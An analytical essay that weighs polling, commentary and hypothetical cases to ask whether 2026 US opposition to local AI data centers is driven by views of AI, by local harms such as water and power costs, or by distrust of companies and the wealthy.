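# Is American opposition to AI data centers in 2026 really about AI?

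## What Gallup asked, and what "about AI" can mean

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, with its own power supply and cooling. An AI data center is built mainly to train AI models or run them for users, and it is usually larger and uses more power than older kinds. In March 2026 the polling company Gallup found that 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Few commentators dispute that the opposition is real, but they disagree about whether people object to the buildings, the technology inside them, or the companies and officials who want them built.

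The scale of the buildings matters to that dispute. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for members of Congress, links the rise of "hyperscale" data centers to the demands of computing tasks such as AI. These sites hold at least 5,000 servers on at least 10,000 square feet, and some cover a million square feet or more. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a single cabinet of AI chips can draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioners cannot remove that much heat, so operators cool the chips with liquid, and some then shed the heat by evaporating water outdoors. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, sits on 875 acres and will need about as much electricity as Seattle.

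Companies are building so many data centers because training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of computing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of combined capital spending in 2026 on data centers, chips and other infrastructure, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Data centers of all kinds used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that their share will reach 11.8% in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%, and that AI servers will account for 55% of data center electricity by then.

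### The March survey

Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,000 adults by telephone from March 2 to March 18, in all fifty states and the District of Columbia, with a margin of error of four percentage points either way. It published the results on May 13. It had never asked about data center construction before, so the survey has no earlier Gallup figure to stand beside. The answers, in percent, were these:

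| | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor | 7 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Somewhat favor | 20 | 25 | 17 | 19 |
| Somewhat oppose | 23 | 24 | 26 | 19 |
| Strongly oppose | 48 | 39 | 48 | 56 |
| No opinion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Opponents outnumber supporters in every party. About 63% of Republicans, 74% of independents and 75% of Democrats are opposed, combining the two kinds of opposition. The gap between Republicans and Democrats is wider on strong opposition (17 points) than on opposition overall (12 points).

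*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), Gallup's own write-up, reports opposition of 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. The 1,000 respondents were split among these four regions, so each figure comes from a few hundred people at most, and small gaps such as the one between East and West may be noise. Women were more likely than men to be strongly opposed (55% to 43%). Jones found no meaningful difference in total opposition by age, race, education or income, or between city and country residents.

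Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence ..." It modeled this on its long-running question about local nuclear plants, which also names the plant's purpose. Respondents had therefore just heard that the data center was for AI, and someone who dislikes AI had a reason to say no before thinking about a water main or a substation. Gallup didn't tell them how large the building would be, how much water it would draw, how many people it would employ or who would own it, so they had to fill in those details themselves.

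The rest of the interview had the opposite effect. Gallup asked the construction question in its annual environment survey, after interviewers had read out a list of environmental problems that included "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers". Some 46% worried about this a great deal and another 24% a fair amount. People therefore had both AI and environmental damage in mind when they answered the construction question, so the 71% cannot be a clean measure of their feelings about either.

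Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) offers a rough check on how much the mention of AI added to opposition. Its April survey of 2,702 registered voters used two descriptions of data centers, one naming AI among the technologies they power and one saying only that they store information and process data. Opposition to building them across the country was 55% with AI in the description and 51% without. Opposition to building them in the respondent's own area was about 65% with either description. So Gallup would probably have found a large majority against local construction even if its interviewers had never said "AI". This doesn't show that AI was absent from people's minds, because by the spring of 2026 many voters may have thought of AI as soon as they heard "data center", even if the question didn't mention it.

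Jones also found that 78% of people worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, against 52% of those not worried. The gap was smaller for worry about the supply and cost of energy, 73% against 65%. These are correlations, and people who worry about the environment may also differ from others in their view of AI.

Jones concluded that most Americans seem to be taking a "not in my backyard" (NIMBY) attitude, which usually means opposing a project near one's home while accepting it elsewhere. Gallup did not ask about data centers elsewhere, but Change Research did. It found roughly 53% opposed to building them nationally and 65% opposed to building them locally. If nearly everyone who opposes them nationally also opposes them locally, only about 12% of respondents object just to those in their own area.

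### Four meanings of "about AI"

"About AI" can mean at least four things, so two people who accept all these numbers could disagree over whether the opposition is about AI and both be right.

In the *stated* sense, opposition is about AI if opponents name AI when asked why they object. This is the easiest meaning to measure. The news site Zeale used it in *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them*, which reported that the opposition seemed to come from environmental and quality-of-life concerns "rather than objections to AI itself". Its evidence was a follow-up question about reasons that Gallup asked a separate panel in April. Stated reasons can be unreliable because people do not always know why they oppose something, and at a public hearing they have a strong incentive to give a reason that a zoning board can act on.

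In the *causal* sense, opposition is about AI if attitudes to AI produce it, so that it would shrink if people thought better of AI and the data centers stayed the same. This can be true even if nobody mentions AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this kind of case. It reports that arguments about tangible costs and benefits win only a few points of support, and infers that those costs and benefits were never people's "true objection". The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the true objection, and AI is only one candidate. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* reports that local opposition rose from 49% to 61% after the spring, while expectations of how AI would affect the country barely changed. If opinions of AI were the whole cause, those expectations should have worsened as opposition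 rose. But people who already disliked AI could have started opposing data centers only when they noticed them, so this evidence weakens the causal claim without refuting it.

In the *aim* sense, opponents try to block data centers because they want to slow AI down. A campaign could have that effect without having that aim. Spotlight PA (2026) described activism against data centers as one of the only counterbalances to the rise of AI, which may well be true, but it could be true even if no one became an activist for that purpose. If a rejected project goes up in the next county, an opponent who wants to slow AI should be unhappy, while one who only wanted it out of their own area should be relieved.

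In the *symbolic* sense, the data center stands for AI, and people oppose the building as a way of opposing the technology, whether or not doing so slows anything down. Axios (2026) reported that, according to polling by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises leading AI labs, data centers had become a "stand-in" for anger at a future many Americans do not want. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How America Turned Against the AI* suggests that data centers might work as a symbol because they are too large and strange to take in, so people can project onto them whatever they hope or fear. If the building is a symbol, repairs such as quieter fans should not help much, because they don't change what it stands for.

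A hypothetical case shows how much these meanings can differ. Ruth lives in a county where a developer has proposed an AI data center. At the hearing, she talks only about the aquifer. Yet a vegetable cannery at the edge of town uses as much water as the data center would, and she would not mind a second cannery.

By the stated test, Ruth's opposition is not about AI. She said water, and she meant it.

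The causal test is harder to apply. Her acceptance of the cannery shows that water alone does not decide the matter for her, but not what does. She may accept it because it employs two hundred of her neighbors, or because she knows the family that owns it. But if she thinks canned beans are worth the water and chatbots are not, and would let the data center use the water too if she came to value AI, then her opposition is about AI in the causal sense. Her complaint about water is still sincere, because her opinion of AI determines how much water she is willing to give up for it.

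Ruth's opposition is not about AI under the aim test. She has no plan to slow AI, and she would be content if the developer put the same building two counties away, over a different aquifer.

To apply the symbolic test, suppose the developer replaces evaporative cooling with air-cooled chillers, which, as Epoch AI explains, let a site reuse much more of its water. Ruth is satisfied, so she was objecting to the water use itself rather than to something the building symbolized. Her neighbor also complained about water, but he returns the next month to complain about the hum, and the month after that about the lights. He seems much more likely to be objecting to what the building symbolizes, though he may simply have noticed the hum and disliked it.

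A reporter who interviewed Ruth would write that she was worried about water. A researcher who could change her opinion of AI and then ask her about the data center again would report that AI was the cause. The developer could have won her over by using different chillers, without knowing whether the reporter or the researcher was right.

### Three readings of the opposition

Explanations of the Gallup result mostly fall into three groups, and each leads to different expectations about the evidence.

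On the *local-harms reading*, people oppose data centers because of what they believe about their effects on local electric bills, wells, quiet, traffic and land. A resident who is mistaken about how much water a data center uses still fits this reading. If the reading is right, beliefs about local effects should predict who is opposed, opposition should fall when people learn that a particular project will not do the harm they feared, and other buildings that people think equally harmful should be about as unpopular. Which local effects count is disputed. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, describes polling in which a data center's effect on community life was a bigger question for many Americans than its effect on power bills.

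The *anti-AI reading* is that people oppose data centers mainly because they fear, dislike or want to slow AI. This is chiefly a claim about what causes the opposition, though it sometimes also covers what opponents aim to achieve or what data centers symbolize to them. It could be true even if few opponents mention AI in a poll. The useful evidence comes from varying the AI connection while keeping the building the same, or from testing whether data centers draw more opposition than buildings that impose similar burdens. In the same March survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, compared with 71% for a local data center. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, made a randomized comparison with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concluded that people weigh those facilities on their merits but treat a data center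 proposal as a chance at "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

On the *general-distrust reading*, people oppose data centers because they distrust tech companies, wealth, officials or large construction in general, and AI happens to be what the rich and powerful are building this year. Supporters of this reading can cite Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), in which 64% of respondents agreed that America is rigged for the elite. That result shows that distrust is widespread, but not that it turns people against data centers. The reading would have better support if opposition depended on who is building and how the deal was made, and if the same people resisted a tech company's warehouse or office park about as strongly.

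Some findings fit more than one reading. A data center polling worse than a nuclear plant fits the anti-AI reading, but it also fits general distrust if people trust power companies more than Meta, and local harms if people believe the data center would do more damage to the area. Different readings may also hold for different people. The political scientists and organizers whom Spotlight PA cites see no single ideology behind the backlash, and 71% of American adults is well over 150 million people, who need not all have the same reason.

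## The argument that the opposition is not about AI

Writers who say the opposition is not about AI disagree about its cause. Some blame misinformation, and others blame years of news stories about water and power. Still others point to an old unease about computers, resentment of billionaires, or dislike of any large construction project. A survey result that counts against AI as the cause may also count against some of these explanations.

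### Harmless buildings and mistaken neighbors

The simplest version of this argument starts from the claim that data centers do little damage. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) says they have "limited negative externalities", meaning limited harm to outsiders, and great economic importance. Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* attributes the hostility mostly to misinformation and social panic. Its main example is Loudoun County in northern Virginia, which had the country's biggest concentration of data centers before the AI boom and is also one of its wealthiest counties. The article reasons that if data centers ruined their surroundings, the damage would be visible in Loudoun, so people elsewhere who expect ruin must be misinformed.

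Even if Loudoun shows that data centers make good neighbors, it doesn't follow that the opposition has nothing to do with AI. People who give a bad reason for opposing something may be mistaken, or they may have a reason they haven't given, which could be dislike of AI. Loudoun can even support the opposite conclusion. If its residents lived with data centers for decades without much complaint, and the national backlash began only after companies started building them for AI, then AI is one of the things that changed. The buildings' size also changed, so the timing does not settle the question.

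If misinformation explained the opposition, people who learned the facts and believed them should mostly stop objecting. In *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, Zvi Mowshowitz draws on material published by the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux to claim that tangible costs and benefits were never the true objection. He says that people don't believe arguments about costs and benefits, and that when they do believe them, they don't care.

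However, people who disbelieve a reassurance may have different reasons for their opposition than people who believe it and remain opposed. Someone who thinks the company is lying when it says a data center will recycle its water is still worried about water. Someone who believes the company but remains opposed must have some other objection, although that could be another local harm, such as noise. How far the material supports Mowshowitz therefore depends on how many people disbelieved what they heard. If most of them did, they could still be objecting to local harms, and they would have remained opposed because they distrusted whoever was reassuring them.

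Mowshowitz thinks people dislike data centers because they combine six things people already dislike: AI, big tech, other people holding data about them, big money, ugly construction, and projects that bring few jobs. He compares data centers with transmission lines, which he thinks have almost no downsides but which poll about as badly as coal plants. He infers that part of the hostility is toward building anything at all. The list is plausible, but a list of six causes can fit almost any poll result. To refute it, someone would have to show that one or two of the six account for nearly all of the opposition.

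### Masley's argument from what people say and what else they accept

Andy Masley, a blogger who worries that AI could soon become extremely dangerous, published a more careful version of this argument in August 2026. He warns that commentators assume such an intense backlash must secretly be about something bigger than buildings, and that each concludes it is about whatever they already cared about. Critics of big tech see a revolt against big tech, people in AI safety see fear of reckless AI progress, and people who think AI is a fraud see a public that has noticed the fraud. Masley would find it satisfying if the opposition came from the fear of AI that he shares, which makes him suspicious of that explanation.

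He himself concludes that people mostly object to data centers because they believe specific claims about them, many of which he considers false. He admits that this conclusion suits him too, and tells readers to treat it with some skepticism. He has repeatedly written to dispute such claims, so he would be well placed to answer a backlash based on them.

Masley tests rival explanations by asking what else would be true if they were right. If people opposed data centers to punish tech companies, they would dislike the companies about as much as the data centers and would also oppose the companies' other buildings. But in the polls he cites, more people like than dislike Amazon, Google, Microsoft and even Meta, and Amazon's warehouses are among the most popular buildings compared. He adds that blocking a warehouse would do more to curb Amazon's power over a town than blocking a data center,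 because the warehouse changes how the town shops.

Americans view "big tech" as a whole less favorably in polls, but Masley discounts these results. He suspects that Americans would dislike almost any industry with "big" in front of its name, and that they would dislike "big ag" while still thinking well of farmers.

This is good evidence against punishment as a motive but weaker evidence against distrust, because a person can enjoy next-day delivery and still doubt what Amazon says about how much water a building will use. A nearby warehouse also benefits residents in a way that a nearby data center, which serves users everywhere, does not. Masley considers that reply and finds it odd that people resisting tech companies' influence would make an exception for the building that extends it furthest into their lives. That would be odd for someone determined to curb Amazon, but most people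 who distrust a company probably aren't trying to curb it. His argument would fail if a data center proposed by a local hospital met much less opposition than an identical one proposed by Meta.

Masley argues that AI is not the main cause, based partly on what opponents say. Gallup asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, and he calculates from the answers that at least three-quarters did not mention AI. He interprets a July Fox News poll that asked for a "primary reason" the same way. He qualifies his conclusion by saying that the backlash isn't mainly about AI, "at least not consciously".

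People may hold a view without thinking to write it down. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* reports a May survey that gave 1,000 people a list of considerations to choose from. Of those people, 43.7% chose job losses from AI or automation, and 36.5% chose AI changing society for the worse. A list can also prompt people to choose concerns they hadn't thought of, so the true share may lie somewhere between the two methods' results. Still, the unprompted answers alone probably undercount the people who are concerned about AI.

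Masley also argues that concern about AI is a poor explanation for the sharp rise in opposition to data centers, because that concern has been steady. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since about the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Yet Heatmap, a climate news outlet, found registered voters evenly split on a local data center in August 2025 and 71% opposed to one the following May. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern of steady views on AI and rising opposition to data centers.

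This is evidence against a growing dislike of AI as the cause. Like the Annenberg figures, though, it isn't evidence against an older dislike that people acted on only when companies proposed more data centers. Masley's own conclusion allows for something like this. He suggests that AI contributes mainly because people's opinions of it are too mixed for them to bother checking whether the bad things they have heard about data centers are true. He also finds it plausible that voters who see no benefit in what data centers do are more willing to criticize them.

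Ruth would be that kind of voter if she thought canned beans were worth the water but chatbots were not. So even if Masley is right that opponents seldom talk about AI, their opinion of AI may still decide how they feel about a data center.

The strongest evidence against Masley's argument would probably be a large fall in opposition when people learn that a data center is not for AI. ITIF's *Data centers are Americans' least favored form of development* reports something close to this. In an August 2026 survey for the technology-policy think tank, majorities supported building more data centers in America for online banking or video streaming, but support dropped when the purpose was training AI models. Masley had noticed that AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, and his explanation is that people may correctly assume AI data centers are far larger and oppose them for their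 size. A fair test would hold size, water use and power use constant and change only the purpose.

### Years of stories about water and power

Masley thinks news coverage, rather than AI or the tech companies, turned people against data centers. He argues that between 2023 and 2025, nearly every outlet that ordinary Americans trust told them that strange new buildings were arriving without the neighbors' knowledge and using disturbing amounts of water and energy. His examples include a Washington Post article about AI using a bottle of water to write an email and a New York Times report on household taps that ran dry after Meta built a data center next door.

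Masley thinks some of this coverage was right. He considers the trouble at Elon Musk's Memphis site, where residents complained about the air, one of the biggest real problems at any data center in recent years. But he thinks some of the most influential numbers were badly misleading. Bloomberg reported a 267% rise in a wholesale electricity price. According to Masley, that figure came from one point on the grid, near a New York nuclear plant that had recently closed. The fact-checking site PolitiFact later found that CBS News had presented the figure as a rise in household bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren was among the politicians who repeated the mistake.

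In Masley's account, reporters passed on residents' fears without comparing a project's water or power use to anything else in the area. Social media spread the claims further, until educated people took it for granted that data centers were bad for their neighbors. Then construction sped up, and many of those people learned that their own county was considering one. They could not see why officials would allow something everyone considered harmful. By then, anyone who said data centers were fine sounded like a conspiracy theorist. Masley compares the public's resistance to this reassurance to its justified resistance to anti-vaccine arguments. He adds that joining the opposition may simply be fun, since people enjoy each other's company when they have a common enemy.

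Local harms could explain opposition even among people who don't live near a data center, because they may have read about harms elsewhere. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that only 8% of opponents in Milltown Partners' polling said they knew of a data center near home. But the other 92% could also be opposed because they dislike AI, which doesn't require living near a data center either.

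Timing is also a problem for the media explanation. Masley's headlines run from 2023 to 2025, yet voters polled by Heatmap were still evenly split in August 2025, when most of that period had passed. If steady views of AI can't explain a sudden rise in opposition, years of steady coverage can't explain it alone either. Masley argues that faster construction brought the issue to people who had already absorbed the stories. He may be right, but it could also have brought the issue to people who already disliked AI, so the timing doesn't favor his explanation over the one he rejects.

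Much of the coverage was also about AI. The Washington Post article was about the hidden costs of using chatbots, and an NPR story on the list linked growing emissions at Google and Microsoft to their investment in AI. Readers of such stories learned that data centers used a lot of water because of AI. The coverage is therefore consistent with both Masley's view, that readers came away with a belief about water, and the anti-AI reading, that they came away with a grievance against AI.

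Masley's explanation also requires that people would relent if they learned the truth, and he has retracted his best evidence for this. He had cited a survey as showing that support for a data center rose by 31 points once voters learned that it would reuse the same water for ten years. This appears to be a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, which calls the result a net swing of 31 points and says that the opposition "crumbles when voters get the facts". Masley withdrew the point after a reader noted that the figure seemed to mean only that 31% of people became more supportive, which could include people who still opposed the data center, but less strongly. He has shown that people oppose data centers and hold certain beliefs about them, but without the survey he has no direct evidence that the beliefs cause the opposition.

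His argument would be much weaker if people who follow this coverage closely were no more opposed to data centers than people who ignore it, or if people with accurate ideas about a data center's water use opposed it as often as people with exaggerated ones. The strongest evidence against it would be an experiment in which people accepted a correction but still opposed data centers, which is roughly what Mowshowitz thinks Cremieux's material shows.

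TechSpot, a technology news site, changed Masley's argument when it summarized his post. It said that residents fear having to pay for the substations and transmission lines that AI companies need, and that their concerns are about things they can see, hear or pay for. Masley thinks many of those concerns are false. Both versions fit the local-harms reading, but if Masley is right, better information should reduce opposition, whereas TechSpot's version suggests that a fairer division of the costs should.

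TechSpot's version of the argument can be tested in Oregon. According to its article, the state now requires facilities that use at least 20 megawatts to cover their share of grid costs, and the state's largest utility has raised rates for data centers by 30% while cutting residential rates by 1.3%. If Oregonians who know this oppose data centers as strongly as people in other states do, then concern about who pays for the grid is probably not the main reason for the opposition.

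### Hill and the National Data Center

The writer Zac Hill, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the fight is "at best tangentially about AI". Using the same Gallup question about reasons as Masley, he attributes at most 41% of the opposition to AI-related concerns, and only 14% to negative views of AI itself. Masley's upper limit was 27%. If Hill's 41% is roughly right, "tangentially" understates AI's role, since few political movements have a single cause that accounts for more than that.

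Hill's more original argument is historical. In 1965 a group of social scientists proposed a "National Data Center", an archive of government records on computer tape. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus 2013) traces the idea to a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles. The committee found that twenty federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 tapes. Researchers could not easily use this material or even find out what existed, although the public had paid for it. The committee wanted one center to preserve the data and make it available. Edgar Dunn, a consultant to the federal Bureau of the Budget, endorsed the plan in December 1965 and argued that the greatest need was to link records held in different files.

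Researchers and officials agreed that the proposed center would serve only research, but much of the public feared "Big Brother" and secret government dossiers. The proposal also became mixed up with other worries about privacy, from psychological testing to illegal wiretaps. The government never created the center, and in 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act.

Hill takes his interpretation from the privacy scholar Arthur R. Miller, who called the proposals a "lightning rod for the vague feelings of discontent generated by the computer revolution". He thinks this line explains today's unease better than anything recent. Most people could do nothing about computers, which were widespread and not in any one place, but Congress could reject the National Data Center, a single project with an ominous name.

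It's a good parallel, but it may not help Hill's case. Miller traced the discontent to a new technology. If AI data centers now attract discontent in the same way, AI is the obvious source, and the opposition is about AI in the symbolic sense. Hill could reply that people have been uneasy about computers for sixty years and that AI is only the latest occasion. Researchers could test this by comparing people who feel the same way about smartphones, social media and online payments but differ in whether they dislike AI. If those who dislike AI are much more opposed to data centers, a general unease about computers doesn't fully explain the opposition.

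The critics of the 1960s may also have meant what they said. They feared that the government would combine its records into files on individuals, and Dunn wanted the center because it could link records. They may have exaggerated the danger, but that fear is enough to explain their objection without a theory of vague discontent. They stopped the center, but Kraus notes that later advances in technology and statistics made it easier to share and link data anyway.

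### Billionaires and big construction

Two columnists think people are objecting to the data centers' owners. A column in UnHerd (2026) calls much of the passionate opposition "merely displaced hostility toward tech oligarchs like Elon Musk" and compares it to progressives' treatment of the Keystone oil pipeline. Marks (2026), in *Data center backlash isn't about water. It's about billionaires*, reviews the usual disputes, including the point that golf courses and almond farms use more water than data centers do, and treats them as irrelevant.

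Masley's evidence that people like the companies counts against both columnists' arguments but doesn't refute them, because a shopper can like Amazon and resent Jeff Bezos. The comparison with Keystone has another problem. About 63% of Republicans in Gallup's March survey opposed a local data center, and progressive hostility to Musk cannot explain their opposition. The billionaire explanation would be much weaker if people who admire the very rich opposed data centers about as often as people who resent them, or if a data center owned by a public university were just as unpopular as one owned by Musk.

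In *How anti-data center activists are taking on Big Tech*, the journalist Robert Bryce (2026) sees the opposition as a revolt over land. He compares the opponents to the rural residents who have fought wind and solar projects, and he lists worries about property values, water, electricity costs and the neighborhood. He has found similar rejections and restrictions from Indianapolis to Dublin, which suggests that the cause isn't specific to American politics. These cases don't show whether people object to the land use or to AI, because companies are building AI data centers in other countries too. Bryce's explanation would fail if data centers met much more resistance than other projects that people expect to do as much damage.

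Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Salata Institute's survey, found support for a view close to Bryce's. The survey asked 1,000 Americans how various large facilities would affect prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life in their area, and whether they would support a data center, a petrochemical facility, a car factory or a large warehouse nearby. He concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. ITIF's August 2026 survey fits that view less well. Its respondents favored data centers least among the forms of development, and they supported office space for an AI laboratory less than data centers for online banking, although they broadly supported offices in their own communities. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Ansolabehere's respondents answered in November 2025, before much of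 the rise in opposition. Americans may have judged data centers like other industrial projects then and stopped doing so by the following summer. In that case, Bryce's explanation would fit the early opponents better than those who joined them in 2026.

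## The argument that the opposition is directed at AI

Most Americans have no say in how companies develop AI, but their county board can deny a permit for a data center. Writers who think AI is the real target of the opposition start from this difference. One Vox essay is headlined "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, which quotes that headline, similarly argues that data centers have become a "proxy" for what citizens think of AI because they are its most visible part.

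This would also explain why people who had long disliked AI might turn against data centers only when companies proposed more of them. But people also go to zoning hearings to fight apartment buildings and quarries, because residents have some power there. Opponents of AI can use a hearing to fight it, but that doesn't show that most people there came for that reason.

### Two claims about an "off switch"

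*Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash* (Garimella, 2026) explains the fight by arguing that, for the first time in twenty years, ordinary people control something big tech companies need, namely land, zoning and permits. *AI Has No Off Switch* (Fowler, 2026) goes further and presents people whom police have dragged out of town meetings as asking for a way to turn AI off.

Calling local opposition an off switch combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that people oppose data centers in order to slow AI, and the second is that blocking data centers would slow it.

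Suppose Ruth's county turns down the data center to protect the aquifer, and the developer can't find another site with enough electricity for two years. The company trains its next model later than planned, so Ruth has slowed AI, although she only wanted to save the water. In the next state, Dale wants to slow AI because he fears it will put his daughter out of work, and he organizes his neighbors against a data center. They win, but the developer already has a permit for a second site and opens there on the original date, so their win doesn't slow AI.

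Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes scattered local objections growing into a national, bipartisan movement that could slow American AI. Better Future Media's *A nationwide movement against AI data centers is starting to win* gives a similar account from the movement's side. Readers can learn little from such accounts about why people joined.

### Data centers as leverage

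In *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech*, organizers Taylor and Levin (2026) reject the charge that the movement is only NIMBYism. They call data centers a "choke point that people can reach out and touch" and ask where else people could push back against deepfakes, autonomous drone strikes or algorithms that eliminate jobs. They argue that AI is hard to confront because it is "everywhere and nowhere", but a data center is a physical place where neighbors can gather, work with people whose politics they don't share, and face companies that would otherwise ignore them.

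Taylor and Levin mostly want bargaining power from the fight over data centers. They support a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on building data centers until laws limit the harms. The moratorium would work like a strike. Workers who strike for higher pay don't want the factory to close for good. Similarly, people could be using data centers to fight for rules on AI even if they don't want to slow it.

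Like Taylor and Levin, the academic Holly Buck wants democratic control of AI. But in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), she calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. Taylor and Levin reply that she doesn't explain how else to get democratic control while tech executives have direct access to the president and the money to influence politicians. They quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout, who thinks Google won't follow any rules "without people showing force".

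That argument is about tactics, and it could be right whatever brought people into the movement. Taylor and Levin's evidence about motive is mixed. They draw on their own organizing and reporting to list the concerns that participants share: utility bills, energy and water use, noise, light, damaged soil, few good local jobs and unchecked corporate power, along with job losses from AI and harmful uses of AI such as fake nude images of teenagers. People could make most of these complaints about any building with the same effects.

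Taylor and Levin treat this breadth as a strength, and it probably does help the movement grow. But it weakens the movement's bargaining position on AI if a company can satisfy the members one at a time. Someone who joined over her electric bill may leave once the company agrees to pay for the new power lines.

Tech companies seem to be trying to address local objections. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) that companies have to answer local concerns about electricity and water with specifics. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments in communities where it owns or plans data centers. If towns that receive such offers stop objecting, their residents probably weren't holding out for AI regulation. Garimella doubts that money will work, because people see a bigger incentive as a warning sign. That reaction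 would suggest distrust of the companies at least as much as dislike of AI.

### Do opponents want to slow AI?

The tech newsletter Platformer (2026) identifies fear of losing one's job to AI as a primary anxiety behind the opposition. That fear doesn't depend on living near a data center, and Garimella notes that the opposition doesn't either.

But people can fear for their jobs without opposing a data center in order to protect them. Blocking one data center in Michigan won't save an accountant's job in Ohio, and most people presumably know that. The fear may instead make them less willing to put up with noise or higher bills, much as Ruth's opinion of chatbots might affect how much water she would give up. In that case, AI would be a cause of the opposition, but opponents wouldn't be trying to slow it down.

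An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams attributes the movement's support across party lines to material harms. According to the article, people on the left worry about the environment, people on the right object to tax breaks for developers, and both dislike rising power prices. Organizers who want to keep this coalition together have good reason to talk about power bills and avoid AI, on which members may disagree, so their speeches are a poor guide to what individual members want.

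Descriptions of the other opponents by people who do want to slow AI are more informative. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, a LessWrong post, proposes an alliance with the opponents of data centers, whom it describes as fervent about energy and water. The writer doesn't consider a moratorium good policy but would tolerate parts of one if that strengthened the "anti-AI bloc". *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, another LessWrong post, also attributes much of the opposition to complaints about water and energy.

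Both writers fear AI and would presumably welcome evidence that millions of Americans do too, but neither thinks the opposition to data centers shows this. However, the second writer thinks the environmental complaints are wrong, and so also had a reason to keep the two causes separate.

### A mixture of dislikes

Mowshowitz's LessWrong post traces the hostility to six dislikes. He gives AI a larger role than Masley does, but doesn't make it the only cause. He thinks many opponents want to stop AI, while many others are rejecting technology or powerful people in general. In his view, AI isn't a pressing issue for most voters, but a data center gives people who oppose AI something physical to act on. He gives jobs the most weight among the worries about AI. He also fears that AI could wipe out humanity, but thinks this danger contributes less to the opposition than it should.

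He is skeptical of Hill's attempt to divide the opposition into percentages because he doubts that people know why they are opposed. He thinks they assume there must be a catch and then adopt whatever reason is available. He argues that secrecy agreements between officials and developers cause outrage only because people have already lost trust.

Mowshowitz attributes the sudden rise in opposition to several changes. AI became more visible and began to affect the job market. Companies wanted so many sites that they pushed into less receptive communities. People also joined the opposition because others had, including some who had kept their doubts to themselves until they saw how many people shared them.

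The push into less receptive communities can explain the increase in local fights but not the shift in national polls, which survey people everywhere, not just where companies want to build. A bandwagon effect can explain the shift in the polls, but it could magnify a small initial worry about water as easily as one about AI, so it doesn't show what started the opposition.

Suppose the federal government proposed a data center to store tax records. It would not involve AI, big tech or private fortunes, but it would still hold personal data, look ugly and create few jobs. If Mowshowitz's mixed model is right, opposition should fall but remain considerable. If people object only to AI, opposition should nearly disappear, and if they object only to noise and water use, it should hardly change.

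### If the data center goes somewhere else

People on both sides of the moratorium debate accept that blocking data centers would slow AI. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, argue against a national halt because "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." Buck expects successful moratoria to deprive AI models of the energy they need. According to Axios, Republicans and AI executives feared in August that a shortage of new data centers would hold back better models and lead investors to question the industry's enormous spending.

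So far, though, opponents have won local halts but not a national one. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, reported more than 300 local moratoriums by the end of October. They also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, with construction already well advanced on nearly half of it. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In New York, an order pausing environmental permits for larger sites had delayed nearly one gigawatt, about a week of national construction at the pace SemiAnalysis expects.

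These figures show that the opposition hasn't stopped the boom. It may still have had some effect, but the figures can't settle that because nobody knows how much companies would have built if no one had objected.

One likely reason is that a developer that loses in one county can apply in another, and the United States has more than 3,000 counties. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, add that campaigns seem to do best against speculative, early proposals that had little chance of going ahead anyway. Developers with more money can sometimes build even where they were rejected. In Saline Township, Michigan, officials voted against a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township, which has about 3,000 people, and forced a settlement that let them build.

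Companies could also build their data centers abroad. Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that they may look to Latin America. Mowshowitz worries more about the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He respects people who support the movement because they think AI could end humanity, but he thinks they are wrong even given that concern, because he expects the chips to go to other countries and do more harm there. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* also considers data centers in orbit, which might escape local politics, but raises serious doubts that anyone can build them affordably.

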